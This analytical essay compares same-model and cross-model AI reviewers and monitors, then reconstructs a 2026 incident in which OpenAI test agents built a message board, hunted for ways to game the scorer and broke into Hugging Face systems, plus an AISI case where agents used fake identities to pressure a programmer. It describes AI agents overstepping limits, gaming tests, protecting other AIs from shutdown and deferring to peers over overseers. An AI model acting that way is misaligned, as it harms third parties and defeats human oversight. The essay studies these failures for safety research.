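*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 programming problems to test whether a different model is always the better reviewer, as it would be if shared blind spots were the main problem. The reviewer could read and rewrite a draft but not run it. The table shows how many of the final programs worked.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by a copy | Reviewed by the other model |
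|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

The number of drafts that each reviewer repaired or broke explains the pattern. Of Codex's 33 faulty drafts, a copy of Codex repaired 21 and Claude repaired 26. Of Claude's 10 faulty drafts, Codex and a copy of Claude each repaired 3. But Codex broke 13 of Claude's working programs, while the copy of Claude broke only 3.

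The models' ability seems to matter more here than the difference between them. Claude alone did slightly better than the best result in the top row, at about half the cost. It may have improved Codex's drafts simply by solving the problems itself.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, also had other models review the 30 pieces of work. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 percent, against 28.6 percent for the fresh copy of Claude, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored only 24.0 percent, so being a different model was not enough to make it a good reviewer.

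Using two different models helped when Song combined two reviews. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two copies of Claude found 42.7 percent. However, two copies of GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Even the two different models tended to miss the same errors. Song's counts imply a correlation of 0.31 between their misses, and the pair would have found 64 percent if the misses had been independent.

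The same trade-off follows from the joint-miss formula when the checkers differ in ability. If they miss shares $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q_1 q_2 + r\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}$$

Suppose the first checker misses 20 percent of errors. Adding a copy with the same miss rate, and a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, leaves 13.6 percent of errors undetected. Adding a weaker model instead, with a miss rate of 40 percent and a correlation of only 0.3, leaves 13.9 percent. The weaker model helps almost as much as the copy because its misses are less correlated with the first checker's.

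### The case for same-model checkers

A company that uses the best available model can't easily find a different, equally able model to judge the answers, and a weaker judge can't recognise some correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge without an answer key marks a correct answer wrong if its own answer would have been different.

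A copy may also understand the work better than a different model does. On programs, Song's fresh copy of Claude scored 40.7 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8 percent with the same prompt. In some of their false alarms, the other models claimed that real tools or features mentioned in the work did not exist, probably because they had not learned about them. But on tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 40.7 percent and the copy scored 24.5 percent, so familiarity is not always an advantage. Claude had also planted the errors, and a model's copies may find planted errors more easily than its natural mistakes.

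*VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a checker can improve on a writer with the same weights because it works differently. It can compare several attempts at a task and investigate where they disagree. It can focus on a single claim, while the writer had to produce the whole answer. It can also look up a source or redo a calculation to settle that claim.

Comparing attempts doesn't expose an error that all of them contain, and copies are especially likely to share one. *VeriHarness* therefore uses separate contexts to challenge claims on which the attempts agree, and checks written by people to catch requirements that every attempt overlooked. Outside evidence is the best way to catch an error that copies share. A program that fails a test does so regardless of what the checker believes about the code, so the test is useful even when the writer and checker are copies. The objection to same-model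 checkers is much stronger for work that nobody can test or check against a source, such as a judgement about strategy.

Anderson argues that a monitor should never be the same model as the agents it watches, and should ideally come from another family, because whatever makes one copy misbehave may also affect the copy checking it. The studies of mistakes on test questions don't settle this, since two models could share many factual errors and still respond differently to a prompt that makes one of them misbehave. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports research in which leading models sometimes acted to protect another AI from shutdown, so a different model may still be lenient.

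A good check also has to affect what the agents do next. In Vaid's experiments, the AI reviewer's rejections did not always stop other agents from copying a cheat.

Operators can measure how much a second copy adds before they rely on it. Han shows that they can estimate $r$ from just two independent verdicts on each of a set of errors the model is known to have made. They could then test a different model on the same errors to see whether it misses fewer, and run both models on correct work to see how much each rejects.

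## Observation: copies in running systems

In July 2026, copies that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another, divided up work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The same month, two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and written reasoning.

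The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models. About 1,200 found a message board that other agents had improvised, and together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents involved were therefore copies of the same model, though each had its own task and budget.

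### Which copies ended up on the board

A copy's task strongly affected whether it joined. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Copies with impossible tasks kept looking for another way because they could not finish and stop. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

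Agents had left notes for one another before. In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file wrote a note asking any other agent to upload it. These agents were not one lasting group, since even the long runs in July lasted only days. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), reporting on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, makes them sound like one by describing agents that worked together for months. OpenAI erased the earlier messages on July 6, two days before the main board appeared. The agents that started the board therefore had to come up with the idea again, either from habits stored in the weights or because they faced a similar problem.

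On July 8 the agents came up with the idea of a board twice. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes separately, and nobody used the first one's version. One would expect such duplication from copies, as with the identical branch names in Anthropic's game project.

Being copies may also have helped the agents understand one another. Newcomers often understood terse messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that copies working on similar tasks already shared that context. Copies in the Cat and Dog game failed to agree on what a light meant, but the light was an arbitrary signal, while the messages on the board used abbreviated words about problems the reader often had too.

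### How roles arose

The founder named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and began by asking for help with it. About ten hours later, a second copy arrived with the same task. It chose a similar name with a different ending to distinguish itself, and mentioned that it had a much larger budget left. The founder reasoned that the second copy could "take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

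In theory, identical copies need some difference between them before they can take different roles. Here, the differences were arrival time and remaining budget. Both resulted from how OpenAI launched the runs, so the handover is not evidence that the successor had a more dominant character. Budget was also a sensible basis for the choice, since a copy that can run longer can finish more projects.

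The successor went on to coordinate projects involving hundreds of agents. It worried about "too many duplicate efforts" and decided to delegate. On July 9 it sent about 20 percent of the assignments on the board, but by July 11 its share had fallen to about 5 percent. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. But other agents sent at least four fifths of the assignments, so no single agent directed the whole group.

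Leadership changed as the work changed. The successor was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator after it made a discovery that gave the group deeper access, and it and others assigned agents to separate "lanes" of work. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the eleven that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. By the next day, another agent had become an important coordinator of what remained. Evidently several copies could fill the role, which suggests that it depended more on a copy's position than on any lasting trait.

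The agents also developed rules for managing shared resources. An agent could claim ownership of a resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. When a file disappeared while its owner was silent, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well when another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto.

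Keeping track of which agent was which also became a problem. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages digitally, and at least 19 had set up signatures by July 13. Copies that write alike probably can't identify one another by style, so they need another way to prove who sent a message.

### Joining and refusing

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them joined it. This probably overstates how willing the model's copies are in general to join an attack, because these agents had already spent hours in a group that was looking for ways to cheat. Most of the roughly 500 board members that never joined had probably stopped running before the attack, so their absence doesn't show that they objected.

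Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An agent could have several motives, and the table leaves out one technical category.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
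| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all of them hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, which could help with their own tasks and everyone else's. Fewer mentioned assignments or helping others. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Vaid's controlled experiments, too, agents became more likely to cheat when they saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

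Refusals were rare. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Objections could also change what others did. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the plan because it meant manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected had probably joined the attack itself, so an agent could respect one limit and ignore another.

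No agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and a search found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and some saw no way to reach anyone. Others took their concerns to the board and treated it as the authority. In DeepMind's mathematics contest, by contrast, some copies complained to the organisers. Those agents ran on a different model and had somewhere to send complaints, and either difference could explain why they did so.

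### What agents gave up for the group

Some of the group's projects needed agents to risk failing their own tasks. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that might end their runs. One reluctant agent was told in a message that it had nothing to lose, since the scorer would reject its work anyway, and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent decided to keep its earlier promise, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

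This looks like a shared goal, but a little concern for others would be enough to produce the same choice. Suppose an agent has a probability $s$ of passing its own task, and sacrificing its run would raise the chance of each of $n$ other agents by $d$. If it gives another agent's success a weight of $\alpha$ relative to its own, the sacrifice is worthwhile when

$$\alpha n d > s$$

If there are 300 others and each gains 0.1 percentage points, $nd$ is 0.3. An agent with a 1 percent chance of passing should then volunteer if $\alpha$ is above about 0.03. An agent with a 50 percent chance should volunteer only if $\alpha$ is above 1.67, so it would have to value another agent's success more than its own.

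Several volunteers thought they were close to the first case. One that still had a very large budget described its own utility as "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment later cancelled its own version minutes before submitting it, because it thought the danger to its task was too great. Agents like these seem to have cared about their own tasks and, to some extent, about other agents' tasks, which fits neither a purely shared goal nor a purely indexical one.

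Much of this effort rested on a false belief. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the answers to its tasks, and submitting them would have earned full marks. But after reading a paper about the test, the agents thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, which OpenAI's version did not do. Wijk and colleagues trace the attack on Hugging Face largely to the search for a way around this nonexistent check.

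The group did correct other mistakes. When one agent wrongly predicted the next wave of system resets, others soon pointed out the error. The belief about the scorer was harder to test because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer. Adding copies that had read the same paper provided no independent check.

### Whether training taught the copies to defer

OpenAI trains its frontier models to hand parts of a job to subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. Its technical report suggests that the improvised channels arose because models learned from this training that collaboration is beneficial, and so collaborated even when the tool was unavailable. Anderson relays the stronger claim that such training made models defer to other agents. This claim goes further because an agent can collaborate without being obedient.

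OpenAI's evidence comes from reviewing the models' reasoning during one of the training runs behind the research model. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This shows that the behaviour got worse during training, but not that the official tool caused it. The model also trained while an improvised board was available, and OpenAI says training reinforced the use of such channels. To separate the two possible causes, OpenAI could train one version of the model without the official tool and another without any improvised channel.

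The evidence for deference is mixed. One agent, asked to risk its run, reasoned, "We should obey collective." Another took the board's failure to forbid using some stolen credentials outside Hugging Face as permission to use them there. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that training to collaborate might explain why agents treated messages as instructions, but the question was outside the investigation's scope. But agents also postponed requests, argued about them and vetoed one another's plans.

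An agent may carry out an assignment because it agrees with the purpose, not because it defers to the coordinator. A better test of deference would be to send agents requests that don't serve their own tasks, some from a coordinator and some from an unknown peer. If the agents obey the coordinator much more often than the peer, anyone who can pose as a coordinator could redirect the group, whatever goals the copies have.

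### Gaps in the evidence

The incident had real victims and involved hundreds of copies interacting for days, which few experiments can match. But Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board. A useful comparison group would be copies of the research model that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the cheating came from the copies influencing each other and how much each would have attempted alone.

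The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although it was one of the two models under investigation. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

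OpenAI had a stake in how both accounts presented the incident. It wrote one and could redact the other, though the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

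The test conditions were also unusual because the agents ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a test created after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result supports the idea of context-dependent misalignment, but it doesn't show how copies with those instructions would respond to a board full of peers already cheating.

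### Separate test runs that shared instructions

Copies of an Anthropic model also found ways to work together across test runs that month. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

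These later agents were probably mostly copies of Claude Mythos 5. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two occurred in a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour therefore wasn't unique to models trained by OpenAI, although Anthropic may also train its models to collaborate.

Copies can also behave differently on the same challenge. AISI's figures imply that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions. One agent took most of these actions in a sustained effort that included inventing fake identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to think that the task had no legitimate solution, which could explain part of the difference. But agents sometimes went beyond their task even with correct instructions.

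AISI describes no leaders or division of labour like those on OpenAI's board. An agent could follow the instructions because they were useful, without caring whether the agent that wrote them succeeded. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it warns that a few events under these conditions can't show how common such behaviour is elsewhere.

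### Individual histories over twelve weeks

Differences had longer to build up in OpenLife, where Masumori and colleagues followed six agents for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a monthly budget and counted as dead if the budget ran out. The agents also wrote files about how to act and who they were, and the software put these files into an agent's context whenever it woke. This creates a loop in which an agent's experiences change its description of itself, which then shapes what it does next.

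A chance feature of the set-up became part of the first agent's history. At first it woke every five minutes overnight and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its self-description around a greeting: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here." After about ten weeks, the main part of its memory contained 2,690 linked items, grouped around themes such as failed attempts to earn money. A fresh copy of the same model would have none of this in its context.

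Two OpenLife agents on the same model were therefore likely to become distinguishable. It is harder to tell what made them differ, because the researchers intervened during the run. They added tools and changed the software, often at an agent's request, and they repaired failures and created accounts for the agents. Several agents also discussed the research, which might have encouraged them to present themselves as individuals.

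A follow-up could first check whether people who read the agents' messages with the names removed can tell two agents on the same model apart as easily as two on different models. The researchers could then give each agent's files to a fresh copy of its model. If the fresh copies immediately behaved like the originals, the agents' individuality would come mostly from their files. The memory transplants in Alisch and colleagues' society suggest that this might happen.
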